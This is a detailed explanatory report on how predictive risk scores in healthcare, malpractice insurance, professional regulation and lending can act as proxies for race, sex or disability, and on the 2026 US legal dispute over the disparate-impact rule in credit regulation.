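A score with a better target can still be inaccurate. UC Davis Health, a Californian hospital system, built a care-management model that predicts emergency visits and unplanned hospital stays. *Developing and Applying the BE-FAIR Equity Framework* (Gupta, Sasaki and colleagues, 2025) compared the model's predictions with outcomes for 114,311 patients. Relative to white patients, the model underestimated the risk of Black, Hispanic, Asian American and Pacific Islander, and multiracial patients. It also underestimated risk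 in poorer neighbourhoods. Unlike the Optum score, which predicted its own target well, the UC Davis model mispredicted its target for these groups, and an ordinary calibration check revealed the error.

Recalibration, which adjusts a model's outputs to match observed rates, can reduce that kind of error. In *Assessing calibration and bias of a deployed machine learning malnutrition prediction model* (2024), a hospital score overstated the risk of malnutrition for both Black and white patients, by different amounts. Recalibration improved its predictions for both groups but left some difference between them. But recalibrating the Optum score to cost would have made almost no difference.

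*Impact of Healthcare Algorithms on Racial and Ethnic Disparities* (Tipton, Leas and Flores, 2023), a US government review, found 17 studies of how medical algorithms affect racial differences in care. Eleven found that algorithms maintained or widened the differences, five found that algorithms narrowed them, and one found no disparity. One of the algorithms that narrowed the differences was a US score for allocating lung transplants, which does not use race. Before its introduction, 43.8% of Black patients and 30.8% of white patients died or became too sick for a transplant within three years of joining the waiting list. Afterwards, the figures were 14.0% and 13.3%.

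### Opioid-risk scores

Patients can miss out on care management if their score is too low, but with opioid-risk scores, a high score can harm them. US states keep databases of the controlled drugs that pharmacies dispense, and software can use a patient's record to score their risk of misuse or overdose. A doctor who sees a high score may refuse to prescribe, and a pharmacist may refuse to fill a prescription.

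Typical warning signs of drug seeking include high doses and prescriptions from several doctors, but a person with a disabling illness may also need strong pain relief and see several specialists. Endometriosis, a painful condition in which tissue similar to the womb's lining grows outside the womb, could raise women's scores in the same way. These warning signs can therefore stand in for disability or sex, and US health rules prohibit discrimination on either basis.

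The target can make this worse. Suppose that 2% of patients misuse opioids, disabled or not. Doctors see disabled patients more often and detect half of the cases among them, but only a quarter of the cases among other patients. The recorded misuse rate would be 1% for disabled patients and 0.5% for everyone else. A model trained on those records will give extra weight to any sign of disability. It could predict recorded misuse perfectly and still rate disabled patients as twice as risky as other patients, even though both groups misuse opioids at the same rate. Recorded misuse overstates disabled patients' relative risk, whereas cost understated Black patients' need.

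Adding more data may not solve this problem. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites a study by Lo-Ciganic and colleagues of 237,259 people on Medicaid, the US public insurance programme for people with low incomes. Adding criminal justice and social service records modestly improved predictions of overdose. Overdose is a more concrete outcome to predict than a doctor's suspicion of misuse, but arrest records used as inputs also reflect where police look for crime. Whether the improvement is worth the risk of bias depends partly on what happens to patients with high scores.

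When a high score leads to an offer of treatment, the main harm is missing someone who needs it. Tipton and colleagues describe a program that reads clinical notes to find patients who need help with opioid misuse. Among patients who were misusing opioids, it missed 32% of Black patients but only 17% of white or Hispanic patients. Raising Black patients' scores would help them get this treatment, but in a prescription-monitoring system it could keep them from getting pain relief.

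### Missed appointments

A clinic knows whether a patient came to an appointment, so predictions of missed appointments have a much more reliable target. Unfairness can come from how the clinic uses an accurate prediction. To avoid empty slots, it may book two patients for the same slot if both seem likely to miss it. If both come, one has to wait or both get a shorter visit.

Suppose patients with cars attend 90% of their appointments and patients without cars attend 70%, because buses are unreliable. The clinic double-books only patients without cars. A patient without a car who arrives then has a 70% chance of having to share the slot, while patients with cars never share. If car ownership differs by race or disability, so will waiting times. The predictions may be free of proxy discrimination under the actuarial definition, because knowing a patient's race would not improve them once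 the clinic knows who has a car, but the longer waits could still amount to disparate impact.

Replacing the target would not fix this, since the clinic wants to predict attendance. The clinic could spread double bookings evenly, but if the two groups are the same size, both patients in a shared slot would then attend 64% of the time instead of 49%. It could also use the same score to offer patients with high scores a lift or a video appointment. This would help people who have trouble attending, and fewer slots would go empty.

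### Health and life underwriting

Future cost is the right target for an insurer setting a premium, but not for a hospital choosing whom to help. If Black patients cost $1,801 less than equally sick white patients, a premium that matched expected cost would be lower for them. The score that kept them out of care management would then benefit them, although the lower premium would reflect care they did not get. The problem arises when a health insurer uses one cost score both to set premiums and to choose patients for extra help.

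Life insurers predict death, which is a more dependable target than cost because deaths are rarely misrecorded. But a score that predicts death can still be biased. Tipton and colleagues describe three studies of four hospital scores that predict death. None of the scores used race, yet all three studies found that they overestimated Black patients' risk of death compared with white patients'. Some hospitals had considered using such scores to ration care in a crisis, giving priority to patients with better chances of survival. If a life insurance score had the same error, insurers would overcharge Black applicants.

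The hospital evidence is mixed. Modenesi and colleagues audited one of the four scores, APACHE IVa, on data from intensive care units. It predicted that 11.0% of patients would die, but 8.1% did. They detected no difference in this error between Black and white patients, but had too few Black patients and deaths to test most subgroups. None of these studies examined a life insurer's own model, so they show how an error could arise in underwriting but not how often it does. The features also need checking. Members of Poon Affat's expert panel warned that words such as "uncooperative" in medical notes can reflect a clinician's bias, which a model could then treat as information about health.

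### Race in clinical formulas

Some clinical formulas have used race openly, most famously the equation for kidney function. Doctors use a patient's age, sex and level of creatinine, a waste product, to estimate how well the kidneys filter blood. A widely used equation from 2009 also multiplied the result by 1.159 if the patient was Black. Its developers had found that Black participants had more creatinine on average than other participants with the same measured kidney function.

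The multiplier made Black patients' kidneys look healthier. In the United States, a patient can start building up waiting time for a transplant once kidney function falls to 20 on the standard scale. A patient with an estimate of 18 would qualify, but the multiplier raised that estimate to 20.9, so a Black patient with the same test result had to wait until the disease got worse. *Artificial intelligence and digital health equity* cites Vyas and colleagues, who found that race-adjusted equations overestimated Black patients' kidney function and contributed to delays in joining the transplant list. In 2021 a national task force recommended a new equation without race.

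The case for removing race is strong here, but a lower estimate can also harm Black patients, because doctors use the same number to set drug doses. If it is too low, a patient may get too little of a drug or be refused it. Paulus and Kent distinguish between these uses. When a score is used to ration something scarce, patients compete for it, and using race raises the same fairness concerns as in lending. A doctor and patient choosing a treatment both want the most accurate estimate. Paulus and Kent argue that including race then improves decisions for every group, provided that it has an important predictive effect that the other features miss. The kidney equation serves both purposes, which is one reason the dispute was hard to settle. Adding a second blood marker, cystatin C, to creatinine is a better solution, because it makes the estimate more accurate without using race.

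In other formulas, leaving out race can hide a real difference in risk. *Artificial Intelligence-Driven Risk Stratification in Chronic Kidney Disease Progression* compares one model for all patients with separate models for each race. The shared model predicted a five-year risk of about 28% for a group of Black patients, but almost 36% of them got worse. The separate model for Black patients came closer, predicting about 30% for a group in which 33% got worse.

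Including race in a model can also correct for poor records. If doctors record family history less completely for Black patients, a file that lists no family history is weaker evidence of low risk for them. A model without race has to give that evidence the same weight for everyone. *Race adjustments in clinical algorithms can help correct for racial disparities* reports that a model without race underestimated Black participants' risk. When the researchers added race, the Black share of the higher-risk half rose from 66.1% to 74.4%, which would give more Black patients access to screening.

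Adding race to the Optum score would have achieved little, because Black and white patients with the same score already cost about the same. In a model that predicted cost from diagnoses alone, adding race could lower Black patients' scores, because they cost less than white patients with the same illnesses. Whether adding race makes a formula fairer therefore depends on what the formula predicts, illness or the care that people managed to get.

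Including race in a risk model may make no practical difference for most patients. AJMC's *Study examines the role of race in disease risk models* reports on models for heart disease, breast cancer and lung cancer. The models with race were better calibrated across racial groups, but versions that averaged race out led to the same clinical decision for at least 95% of patients. The remaining patients are close to a treatment threshold, as was the kidney patient whose estimate was either 18 or 20.9.

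## Scoring doctors through their complaints, claims and patients

Risk scores for doctors predict other people's decisions, such as whether a patient or colleague will file a complaint or whether a patient will sue for malpractice. These decisions depend partly on the quality of the doctor's care, but also on how the patient sees the doctor, how ill the patient was and whether the patient can find a lawyer.

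### The models malpractice insurers use

Insurers have traditionally priced malpractice cover by specialty, location and past claims, but models of individual doctors have existed for years. Rolph, Adams and McGuigan (2007), in *Identifying Malpractice-Prone Physicians*, used an insurer's records on more than 8,000 doctors to estimate each one's tendency to attract claims. The inputs included each doctor's age, sex, training, procedures and hospital. Newer companies use far more data, and almost all public information about their models comes from the companies themselves.

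Indigo, the insurer mentioned earlier that scores doctors on more than 1,500 attributes, has sold malpractice cover in the United States since 2023. *Insuring Against the Incumbents* (Madden, 2026) gives that figure in its introduction to an interview with Indigo's chief executive, Jared Kaplan. In late 2025, Carrier Management reported Indigo's announcement that its software was underwriting 20% of submissions without human involvement. Indigo expected that share to exceed half in 2026. The company is still small. It insures nearly 1,000 providers and has passed $10 million in premiums, according to Pulse 2.0's *Indigo*, in a market that Madden puts at $13 billion.

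In MedCity News' *It's Time for Medical Malpractice Insurance to Emerge from the Stone Age*, Kaplan says the inputs include public socio-economic data and healthcare claims, which are the bills doctors send to patients' insurers. He adds that primary care doctors who prescribe opioids more often than average are more likely to face a malpractice claim. As the earlier opioid example showed, a doctor's opioid prescribing rate may also reflect how many disabled patients they treat.

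Indigo also sells cover through an insurance subsidiary of the American Medical Association. Strazewski reports in *New medical liability insurance offering prices risk more accurately* that the application leaves out questions about past diagnoses of mental illness or substance-use disorder. This protects doctors only if no other feature acts as a proxy for the answers. Three months without billed patients, for example, could indicate an illness or the birth of a child.

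Preverity sells scores to malpractice insurers and does not insure doctors itself. Preverity's president, Gene Boerger, says in Crittenden Medical's *Data-driven decision-making helps manage medical liability risk and improve patient outcomes* that the company has information on over 80% of US physicians. Its scores reflect where doctors practise, what they prescribe, which procedures they perform and which patients they treat. Boerger says the calculation leaves out a doctor's past malpractice claims. But a model of malpractice risk has to learn from somebody's claims, so claims are presumably still the outcome it is trained to predict.

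GoTranscript's *Exploring Proverity's Impact on Malpractice Risk Management with Prof. Larry Van Horn* (2024), a transcript that misspells Preverity's name, explains that the company's data come from the electronic bills that practices send to patients' insurers. Each bill has codes for the diagnosis, the treatment and the place of care. Preverity's feed of these bills omits patients' identities but includes their "high-level demographics". The company says that when it sorted Florida's internal medicine doctors by score, the riskiest fifth were about 16 times as likely to face a claim within a year as the safest fifth. It also suggests that hospitals check a candidate's score before paying for interviews.

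MagMutual, a policyholder-owned insurer, announced a new pricing model in October 2025. Kanich writes in *How MagMutual Is Making Medical Malpractice Insurance Costs More Equitable* that the model accounts for procedures, the quality ratings of hospitals and clinics, and "characteristics of the treated patient population". Kanich does not name these characteristics. Diagnoses would fit the description, but so would patients' age, income or type of insurance.

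### PRONE-HP, an Australian score for regulators

Far more is public about a score that researchers designed for Australian regulators. Spittal, Bismark and Studdert (2019), in *Identification of practitioners at high risk of complaints to health profession regulators*, built PRONE-HP (Predicted Risk of New Event for Health Practitioners) from the records of 715,415 practitioners in 14 professions. The target was a formal complaint about a practitioner's health, conduct or performance, and the data contained 39,575 of these. The researchers trained a survival model, a regression that predicts how soon an event will happen, on 70% of the practitioners and tested it on the rest. They then converted its weights into points:

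points = 6 × ln(hazard ratio), rounded to a whole number

The hazard ratio is the factor by which a feature multiplies the rate of complaints. One earlier complaint multiplies the rate by 2.6, so it adds 6 points (6 × ln 2.6 ≈ 5.7, rounded to 6).

| Feature | Points |
|---|---|
| Sex | Women 0, men 2 |
| Age | Up to 35: 0; 36 to 45: 3; over 45: 4 |
| Location | Major city 0, regional 1, remote 2 |
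| Profession or specialty | From 0 (midwives) to 17 (obstetricians and psychiatrists); nurses 4, surgeons 16 |
| Number of earlier complaints | None 0; one 6; two 8; three 10; four to six 12; seven or more 15 |
| Subject of any complaint in the past year | From 2 (such as treatment) to 9 (substance use); mental health 7 |

A 50-year-old male surgeon in Sydney who received his first complaint, about a patient's treatment, within the past year would score 30 points: 16 for his specialty, 2 for his sex, 4 for his age, 6 for the complaint and 2 for its subject. The researchers classified doctors as high-risk if they scored 30 or more. A female surgeon of the same age with the same record would score 28, below the threshold.

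The raw complaint rate was 4.7 times as high for men as for women, mostly because more men worked in professions that attract complaints. After the model accounted for profession and the other features, men's rate was 1.5 times women's. The study had only group averages for working hours and no data on how many patients each practitioner saw, so sex may still be a proxy for workload.

The score does not use ethnicity as a feature, but it does use profession, and only Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander people can register as Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners. These practitioners start with 9 points, compared with 4 for nurses, and the 9-point estimate is based on just 17 complaints.

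On the test data, the score correctly ranked pairs of practitioners by risk about 77% of the time. About 15% of practitioners scoring 20 to 24 received a complaint within two years, compared with 53% to 54% of those scoring 30 to 34 and about 90% of those scoring 35 or more. The researchers set a separate threshold for each profession, with the following results.

| Profession | High-risk threshold | Flagged practitioners who received another complaint within two years | Practitioners with a further complaint whom the score had flagged |
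|---|---|---|---|
| Doctors | 30 | 93.1% | 17.6% |
| Dentists and dental prosthetists | 30 | 91.6% | 15.3% |
| Chiropractors | 23 | 71.1% | 23.1% |
| Psychologists | 18 | 54.9% | 32.9% |
| Pharmacists | 18 | 39.9% | 24.3% |
| Podiatrists | 16 | 34.0% | 29.6% |
| Aboriginal and Torres Strait Islander health practitioners | 17 | 25.3% | 8.6% |
| Optometrists | 14 | 12.7% | 10.0% |
| Osteopaths | 12 | 8.4% | 29.6% |
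| Other dental practitioners | 12 | 7.3% | 9.9% |
| Physiotherapists | 9 | 7.3% | 17.6% |
| Nurses | 9 | 5.7% | 33.9% |
| Medical radiation practitioners | 6 | 5.5% | 30.3% |
| Occupational therapists | 7 | 5.4% | 19.4% |
| Midwives | 5 | 5.2% | 27.8% |
| Chinese medicine practitioners | 13 | 4.7% | 12.5% |

The 93.1% for doctors is hard to reconcile with the complaint rate of 53% to 54% among practitioners who scored 30 to 34. The 93.1% figure probably overstates the risk of a doctor who just reaches the threshold. The score missed more than four fifths of the doctors who later received a complaint.

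In the professions at the bottom of the table, protected traits can determine the result. A male nurse over 35 with no complaints reaches the threshold of 9, while a female nurse of the same age and record who works in a city does not. Spittal and colleagues consider the score of limited use for nurses. They recommend it mainly for doctors and dentists, to help regulators decide which complaints to examine more closely and which practitioners might need early help.

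### PARS, a US index of patient complaints

Many US hospitals use the Patient Advocacy Reporting System (PARS), which Vanderbilt University developed to alert doctors who receive unusually many complaints. Han, Hamstra and colleagues (2023) describe the system in *Trainee Physician Milestone Ratings and Patient Complaints in Early Posttraining Practice*. Hospitals send Vanderbilt unsolicited patient complaints, and coders sort them into 34 categories, covering matters such as communication, treatment and billing. The resulting index usually covers the past four years and gives more weight to recent and severe complaints. More than 200 hospitals and group practices contribute data on about 70,000 physicians.

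PARS does not need a doctor's age or sex to calculate the index, because it summarises complaints patients have already made. Any bias has to enter through the complaints or their coding. Outsiders would find this difficult to check because Vanderbilt has not disclosed the formula, according to *Risk identification and prediction of complaints and misconduct against health practitioners* (Wang, Ram and Scahill, 2023).

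Han and colleagues compared the index with ratings that 9,340 doctors had received near the end of their training. In their first year of practice, 4.7% of the doctors whose supervisors had rated them lowest for professionalism and communication had a high index, compared with 1.6% of those rated highest. This suggests that complaints partly measure real behaviour, although supervisors and patients could have the same prejudices.

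Men and women did equally well on the index. About 25% of each had at least one complaint. But the doctors had practiced for only a year, so the result does not rule out a difference later in their careers. The researchers could not test for racial differences because the training records lacked reliable data on race.

### Complaints that reflect prejudice

If patients or colleagues complain more readily about doctors from some ethnic groups, a model that learns from complaints will rate those doctors as riskier even if their care is just as good. Past complaints are also inputs to the model, which compounds the error. In PRONE-HP, one unjustified complaint about treatment multiplies a practitioner's predicted complaint rate by about 3.6 for a year, which comes from multiplying 2.6 for having a complaint by 1.4 for its subject.

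Complaint rates differ by ethnicity and country of training. A report for the UK's medical regulator, the General Medical Council, found that overseas doctors were 2.5 times as likely as white UK graduates to be referred over their fitness to practise, and doctors from ethnic minorities twice as likely (cited in *International medical graduates*). *The challenges faced by early career international medical graduates in general practice* reports that 25% of overseas-trained GPs from ethnic minorities received complaints between 2012 and 2016, compared with 17% of UK graduates.

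The evidence from California is similar. Simas & Associates' *License Discipline Data Shows Racial Bias*, a law firm's summary of a state study of 125,792 physician records, reports that Black and Latino physicians were more likely than others to receive complaints. Figures from the Medical Board of California (2014) suggest that a further difference arises after patients complain. In each of three years, Black physicians made up a larger share of investigations than of complaints (5.7% and 4.4% in the last year). Board staff may have treated their cases more harshly, or the complaints may have been more serious.

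Prejudice is a plausible cause, since patients often express it openly. *Resident Physician Experiences With and Responses to Biased Patients* reports a survey of US trainee doctors in which 98% had experienced or witnessed biased behaviour from patients in the past year, and 11% had patients question their credentials or abilities at least once a week. The survey does not show how often such patients complain.

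Other evidence points to real differences in training or communication. *Country of qualification is linked to doctors' General Medical Council performance assessment* notes that results in the regulator's performance assessments differ by country of training, and that these differences match those in a separate exam for GPs. White overseas-trained GPs in the UK also received more complaints, so ethnicity cannot be the whole explanation. The review *Recent research into healthcare professions regulation* lists both language proficiency and a lack of diversity on investigating panels among the factors linked to referrals. Country of training may therefore be a mixed feature, like smoking in the earlier example, carrying some information about how a doctor practises and some about national origin.

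The evidence that patients are prejudiced against doctors because of their sex is weak. *Effect of Physician Gender and Race on Simulated Patients' Ratings and Confidence* cites a meta-analysis of 45 studies, covering more than 100,000 patients, that found negligible differences between ratings of male and female doctors.

In *Assessment of Bias in Patient Safety Reporting Systems*, Burton, Flores and colleagues (2022) examined 401 reports that employees at Stanford's adult hospital had filed about disruptive behaviour by doctors. The mildest incidents, such as sarcasm or an unanswered page, made up 34% of the reports about women and 28% of those about men. They made up 39% of the reports about Asian doctors and 26% of those about white doctors. The researchers see these differences as a sign of possible bias, because staff may report women and minorities for behaviour they overlook in others.

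The numbers also fit a simpler explanation. Staff filed about 5 mild reports for every 100 women on the faculty and 11 for every 100 men. The gap was wider for serious incidents, so mild ones made up a larger share of women's reports. Black doctors were 1.7% of the faculty but accounted for 4.7% of the reports, though those 19 reports concerned only four people.

Past complaints and claims predict future ones, but this doesn't show whether they reflect a doctor's care or prejudice against the doctor. In *Small share of physicians account for bulk of malpractice claims*, Stanford's Freeman Spogli Institute reports that doctors with two paid claims had almost twice the risk of another claim as doctors with one. Some doctors suspect that lawyers target colleagues with a record. *Even One Paid Malpractice Claim Predicts More in the Future* reports the same pattern whether or not paid claims were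 public, which is evidence against this. But a doctor who faces prejudice this year will probably face it next year too, so prejudice would also produce repeat claims.

### Who complains and who sues

Most patients whom negligent care harms never complain. According to the California Research Bureau, the number of complaints about quality of care that the state's medical board receives each year is about a tenth or less of the number of serious injuries from negligence in its hospitals. A doctor's record therefore depends heavily on which patients take action:

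expected claims = number of injuries × share of injured patients who sue

A doctor who injures ten patients, each with a 10% chance of suing, has the same expected number of claims as one who injures five, each with a 20% chance. The first doctor is twice as dangerous, but a model trained on claims would give both the same score.

The evidence suggests that poor patients are not more likely to sue, although many doctors believe they are. Medical Economics reports a review that found that low-income patients on Medicaid sued at the same rate as other insured patients or less often. The review attributes this to limited access to lawyers, because a malpractice case usually requires money up front.

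Complaints to regulators may show the opposite pattern. Wang and colleagues cite a Danish study in which GPs with lower-income patients were more likely to receive complaints or criticism from the disciplinary board. A complaint usually requires no lawyer, which may explain the difference, though the two countries differ in many other ways. If both findings hold more widely, treating poor patients would raise a doctor's complaint-based score but lower their claims-based score or leave it unchanged. A lower claims-based score would not mean safer care, just as low spending did not mean that Black patients were healthier.

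### What patients reveal about their doctor

A model can also learn about a doctor's race from the patient panel. In the United States, minority doctors tend to treat more minority patients, so any feature that reflects patients' race carries some information about the doctor's. This signal can be quite strong because averaging over hundreds of patients removes most of the random variation between them.

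Suppose that minority patients make up 50% of the average minority doctor's panel and 30% of the average white doctor's. Within each group, panels vary by a standard deviation of 15 percentage points. The gap between the groups is then 1.33 standard deviations, and the formula from the discussion of weak signals gives

AUC = Φ(1.33 / √2) ≈ 83%

An insurer that does not record patients' race could still have their postcodes, diagnoses and type of insurance, and many weak signals of race can combine into a strong one. But the ability to infer a doctor's race affects premiums only if expected claims differ by race among doctors with the same patient panel and practice. Prejudiced complaints and lawsuits could cause such a difference. No published figures show how well the models of Indigo, Preverity or MagMutual could infer a doctor's race, or whether the inference would change their prices.

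Scoring doctors on the makeup of their patient panels can disadvantage patients without revealing anything about the doctor. Commenting on a study of malpractice claims, MagMutual notes that doctors with longer hours and a higher-risk mix of patients may face more litigation. If premiums rise with that risk, doctors pay more for treating very sick or disabled people and have a reason to avoid them.

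### Two equally skilled doctors

An invented example shows how these effects combine. Two doctors each treat 1,000 patients, and any patient would fare equally well with either. Healthy patients have a 1% chance of a bad outcome in a year, and seriously ill patients have a 3% chance. Doctor A has 200 seriously ill patients, and Doctor B has 600.

| | Doctor A | Doctor B |
|---|---|---|
| Bad outcomes a year | 14 | 22 |
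| Complaints, if 10% of these patients complain | 1.4 | 2.2 |
| Claims, if 1% of these patients sue | 0.14 | 0.22 |
| Claims, if 1% of A's and 0.5% of B's sue | 0.14 | 0.11 |

The two doctors are equally skilled, but a regulator that counted complaints would rate Doctor B as 57% riskier. A malpractice insurer would do the same if both doctors' patients were equally likely to sue. But if Doctor B's patients were poor and sued half as often, the insurer would rate Doctor B as about 21% less risky.

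Now suppose both panels sue equally often and each claim costs the insurer $100,000, so the expected cost is $14,000 for Doctor A and $22,000 for Doctor B. Half of all doctors have panels like A's and the other half have panels like B's. Minority doctors make up 20% of the first group and 60% of the second. Prejudice leads to extra claims that add $4,000 to every minority doctor's expected cost, whatever the panel.

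| | Panel like A's | Panel like B's | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cost of a white doctor | $14,000 | $22,000 | $8,000 |
| Cost of a minority doctor | $18,000 | $26,000 | $8,000 |
| Unaware price | $14,800 | $24,400 | $9,600 |
| Discrimination-free price | $15,600 | $23,600 | $8,000 |

In the unaware price, $1,600 of the difference between the panels comes from using a doctor's panel as a proxy for the doctor's race. The discrimination-free price removes that $1,600 and keeps the $8,000 that comes from the patients' illness. Minority doctors would still pay about $3,300 more than white doctors on average, because more of them have panels like B's. The discrimination-free price also spreads the cost of prejudice over all doctors without reducing it.

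Doctor B pays $8,000 more than Doctor A and has 400 more seriously ill patients, so each of those extra patients adds $20 to the premium. If those patients are disabled, the insurer is charging the doctor for their disability. A $20 cost might not deter a doctor from accepting a patient, but a cut-off could do more harm. If a hospital refuses to interview anyone who scores above a certain level, Doctor B may miss out on a job because of the same patients.

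### The insurers' reply

Insurers can reply that the $8,000 is real liability, because they have to pay successful claims whether a patient sues because of bad care, bad luck or prejudice. Ignoring the panel would also expose them to adverse selection. Kanich presents MagMutual's model as fairer, since doctors pay only for the risk they bring. Kaplan argues similarly for Indigo, noting that traditional insurers treat ten primary care doctors in one office as nearly identical even though their risks differ.

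This is a strong argument for using panel features to set premiums, if they measure illness and not just who the patients are. It is much weaker when a hospital uses the same score to choose doctors or a regulator uses complaints to judge their safety, because hospitals and regulators care about the quality of care, and a patient's decision to sue or complain measures that imperfectly. The argument also doesn't settle whether the features act as a proxy for the doctor's race in the price.

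Insurers could test whether illness explains why patients' income or postcode predicts claims by adding detailed diagnoses and procedures to their models. If income and postcode then stopped predicting claims, an insurer could drop them and lose little accuracy. If they still predicted claims, the insurer would need to find out whether they reflected poorer care, illness that the diagnoses missed or a greater readiness to sue. Insurers could also track doctors who move to a different practice. If a doctor's claims change along with the patients, the mix of patients is probably the cause. If the claims stay the same, the cause is more likely the doctor.

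To test for a proxy effect, the insurer would need to know doctors' race and check whether expected claims differed by race among doctors with similar patient panels and procedures. If they did, independent experts could read the medical records behind the claims without knowing who the doctor was. If the experts found negligence less often in claims against minority doctors, that would suggest patients sued those doctors more readily for the same care.

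These comparisons need many doctors because claims are rare. Indigo says it has had very few claims so far, so its own data would probably not be enough. Preverity's database is more promising because it covers most US physicians.

### No public bias audits

None of the three companies appears to have published a bias audit of its model. Indigo's *AI Underwriting for Risk Management* warns that insurers must train AI on representative, unbiased data to avoid discriminatory decisions, and recommends audit trails, but it gives no test results for Indigo's own model. Preverity says that several actuaries have independently validated its scores and confirmed that they improve predictions, but a score that relied on a proxy could also improve predictions. Even a published audit might soon be out of date, since Kaplan said in 2025 that Indigo had adjusted its underwriting algorithm 10 to 12 times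 in the previous year.

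## What courts and regulators require to be shown

Outsiders who suspect that a risk score relies on a proxy can rarely inspect the model. To get a court or regulator to inspect it, they must find a law that covers the decision and prove what that law requires. Disparate-treatment claims require proof of intent. Disparate-impact claims do not, but the claimant must show that a practice caused the unequal burden, and the defendant can still win by justifying the practice.

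### Intent and the 2026 credit rule

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act of 1974 bans discrimination in US lending, and Regulation B implements it. From 1977 until 2026, Regulation B recognised an "effects test", its name for disparate impact. Under this test, a lender could defend a practice if it served a legitimate business need and no practice with less disparity could reasonably meet that need as well. The CFPB deleted the effects test in April 2026, and the change took effect on 21 July.

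Under the new official commentary, a lender may use neutral criteria unless they "function as proxies for protected characteristics designed or applied with the intention" of helping or harming people because of those characteristics. A claimant therefore has to prove that a feature works as a proxy and that someone chose or used it with that intention.

The CFPB received about 64,500 comments on its proposal, and most opposed it. Many critics warned that intent is especially hard to prove when an automated model makes the decision. The CFPB answered that using proxies or pretexts for deliberate discrimination remains unlawful. It added that disparate-impact liability could burden developers and users of AI and so hold back models that expand access to credit. It considered any remaining gap in protection to be Congress's choice.

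### The lawsuits against the rule

Two non-profit groups and two fair-lending consultancies sued the CFPB in Washington, D.C. on 27 May 2026, with the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA) as lead plaintiff. Their *Complaint for Declaratory and Injunctive Relief* (2026) argues that the CFPB has misread the statute. One of the consultancies, SolasAI, sells software that detects and reduces bias in credit models. Both consultancies say they have lost work because lenders now have less reason to test.

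The main dispute is whether the credit act's ban on discrimination "on the basis of" race, sex and other traits covers effects as well as motives. NFHA argues that it does, because the Supreme Court used the same words in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971), the employment case that established disparate impact. The CFPB replies that the statutes under which the Court has accepted disparate-impact claims refer more plainly to consequences. The employment statute, for example, covers actions that "otherwise adversely affect" a worker, and the Fair Housing Act covers those that "otherwise make unavailable" a home, but the credit act has no similar phrase.

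The Fair Housing Act also causes the CFPB some difficulty, because in *Inclusive Communities* the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims under two of the act's sections, and the one that covers real-estate transactions has no such phrase either. The CFPB answers that the same section exempts property appraisers who consider factors other than race, and that this exemption would be pointless unless neutral factors could otherwise lead to liability. The credit act's exemptions, by contrast, excuse conduct that would otherwise be disparate treatment, such as using age in a statistically sound credit-scoring system. The distinction is reasonable, but the CFPB concedes that the Court gave little explanation for its reading of the section.

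Commenters also pointed to the act's provision on punitive damages, under which courts consider how far a lender's violation was intentional. They argued that this makes sense only if some violations are unintentional. The CFPB replied that the provision may simply distinguish between degrees of intent.

NFHA's historical evidence is stronger. A 1976 Senate committee report cited *Griggs* as a guide to applying the act, federal agencies accepted disparate-impact claims for decades, and bills to limit the act to intentional discrimination failed in 1995 and 1997. The CFPB gives this history little weight because committee reports and failed bills are not law. It also notes that only two federal appeals courts have found that the act allows disparate-impact claims, with little discussion of its wording, and that two others assumed so without deciding.

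The CFPB and NFHA also disagree about what the effects test did in practice. The CFPB says the test pushed lenders to consider race to even out their results, and that this may be unconstitutional. NFHA responds that the CFPB could not name a single example from five decades. It says lenders instead changed neutral policies, such as how they treated non-taxable income or applicants' criminal records. It adds that approving one creditworthy borrower does not require a lender to refuse another.

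NFHA did not ask for a preliminary injunction, so the rule applies while the case continues. According to Consumer Finance Monitor, a blog by financial-services lawyers, Judge Beryl Howell will decide the case mainly on the CFPB's record of the rulemaking, and the last brief is due on 12 January 2027. In an earlier analysis of the complaint, the blog expected the trial and appeals courts to side with NFHA on disparate impact if they reached the question, but thought that position would face "strong headwinds" in the Supreme Court. The courts may not reach the question, because NFHA also objects to the 32-day comment period, the cost-benefit analysis and the acting director's authority. A ruling on any of these grounds could return the rule to the CFPB without settling what the act means.

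The National Urban League and a Massachusetts association of community developers filed a second case in federal court in Massachusetts on 29 October 2026 (Rouzer, 2026, *Trump Administration Sued Over Rollback of Fair Lending Protections*).

Even if one of these cases succeeds, borrowers may get no remedy for loan decisions made in the meantime. The credit act protects lenders who follow a CFPB rule in good faith, and that protection survives if a court later strikes the rule down.

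State law fills some of the gap. Fourteen state attorneys general promised in September to keep enforcing civil rights protections, including in lending (Smith, 2026, *NFHA Commends State Attorneys General for Affirming Key Antidiscrimination Protections*). New Jersey has its own disparate-impact rule, but the Mortgage Bankers Association has asked a federal court to strike it down, arguing that it forces lenders towards race-conscious choices (Romero, 2026, *Mortgage Bankers Association sues to block New Jersey's new disparate-impact rule*). The CFPB made a similar argument about the effects test.

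### Intent when an algorithm finds the proxy

A training algorithm does not intend to harm anyone, so an intent test applies to the people who built or used the model. If none of them knows that the model relies on race, the claim fails.

A harder case is a lender that learns from an audit that part of a postcode's weight in its model comes from race, but keeps the model because it is accurate. In *Personnel Administrator of Massachusetts v. Feeney* (1979), a constitutional case about hiring preferences for veterans, the Supreme Court held that discriminatory intent means acting at least partly because of the harm to a group, and that acting despite a known harm is not enough. If courts read the credit rule the same way, the lender would probably win.

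A claimant could quote the CFPB's discussion of punitive damages against this result, but it would offer only modest support because the CFPB was interpreting a different part of the act. The CFPB suggested there that intentional conduct can include knowing conduct, and it described even reckless disregard for the law as a form of intentional behaviour.

Better evidence would come from the choices people made while developing the model. For example, a developer might add a feature after seeing that it sorted applicants by race but hardly improved predictions, or reject an equally accurate model with a smaller racial gap and have no explanation. One industry commenter accepted that some of the evidence used in disparate-impact cases could also help prove disparate treatment. Other commenters asked the CFPB to declare that statistical gaps alone can never prove intent, but the agency left that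 question to the courts.

An intent test also gives lenders a reason not to look for proxies, because a lender that never audits its model cannot have known about one, and an audit creates evidence that a claimant may later use. Lenders asked the CFPB to confirm that they could still estimate applicants' race to check their own decisions, but it declined to add this to the regulation. NFHA cites comments from the Consumer Bankers Association and the US Chamber of Commerce as evidence that lenders may stop correcting disparities for fear that the CFPB would treat the correction as discrimination. Mortgage lenders still have a reason to test their models, because the Fair Housing Act covers them too.

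### Effect: claims screening and mortgage approvals

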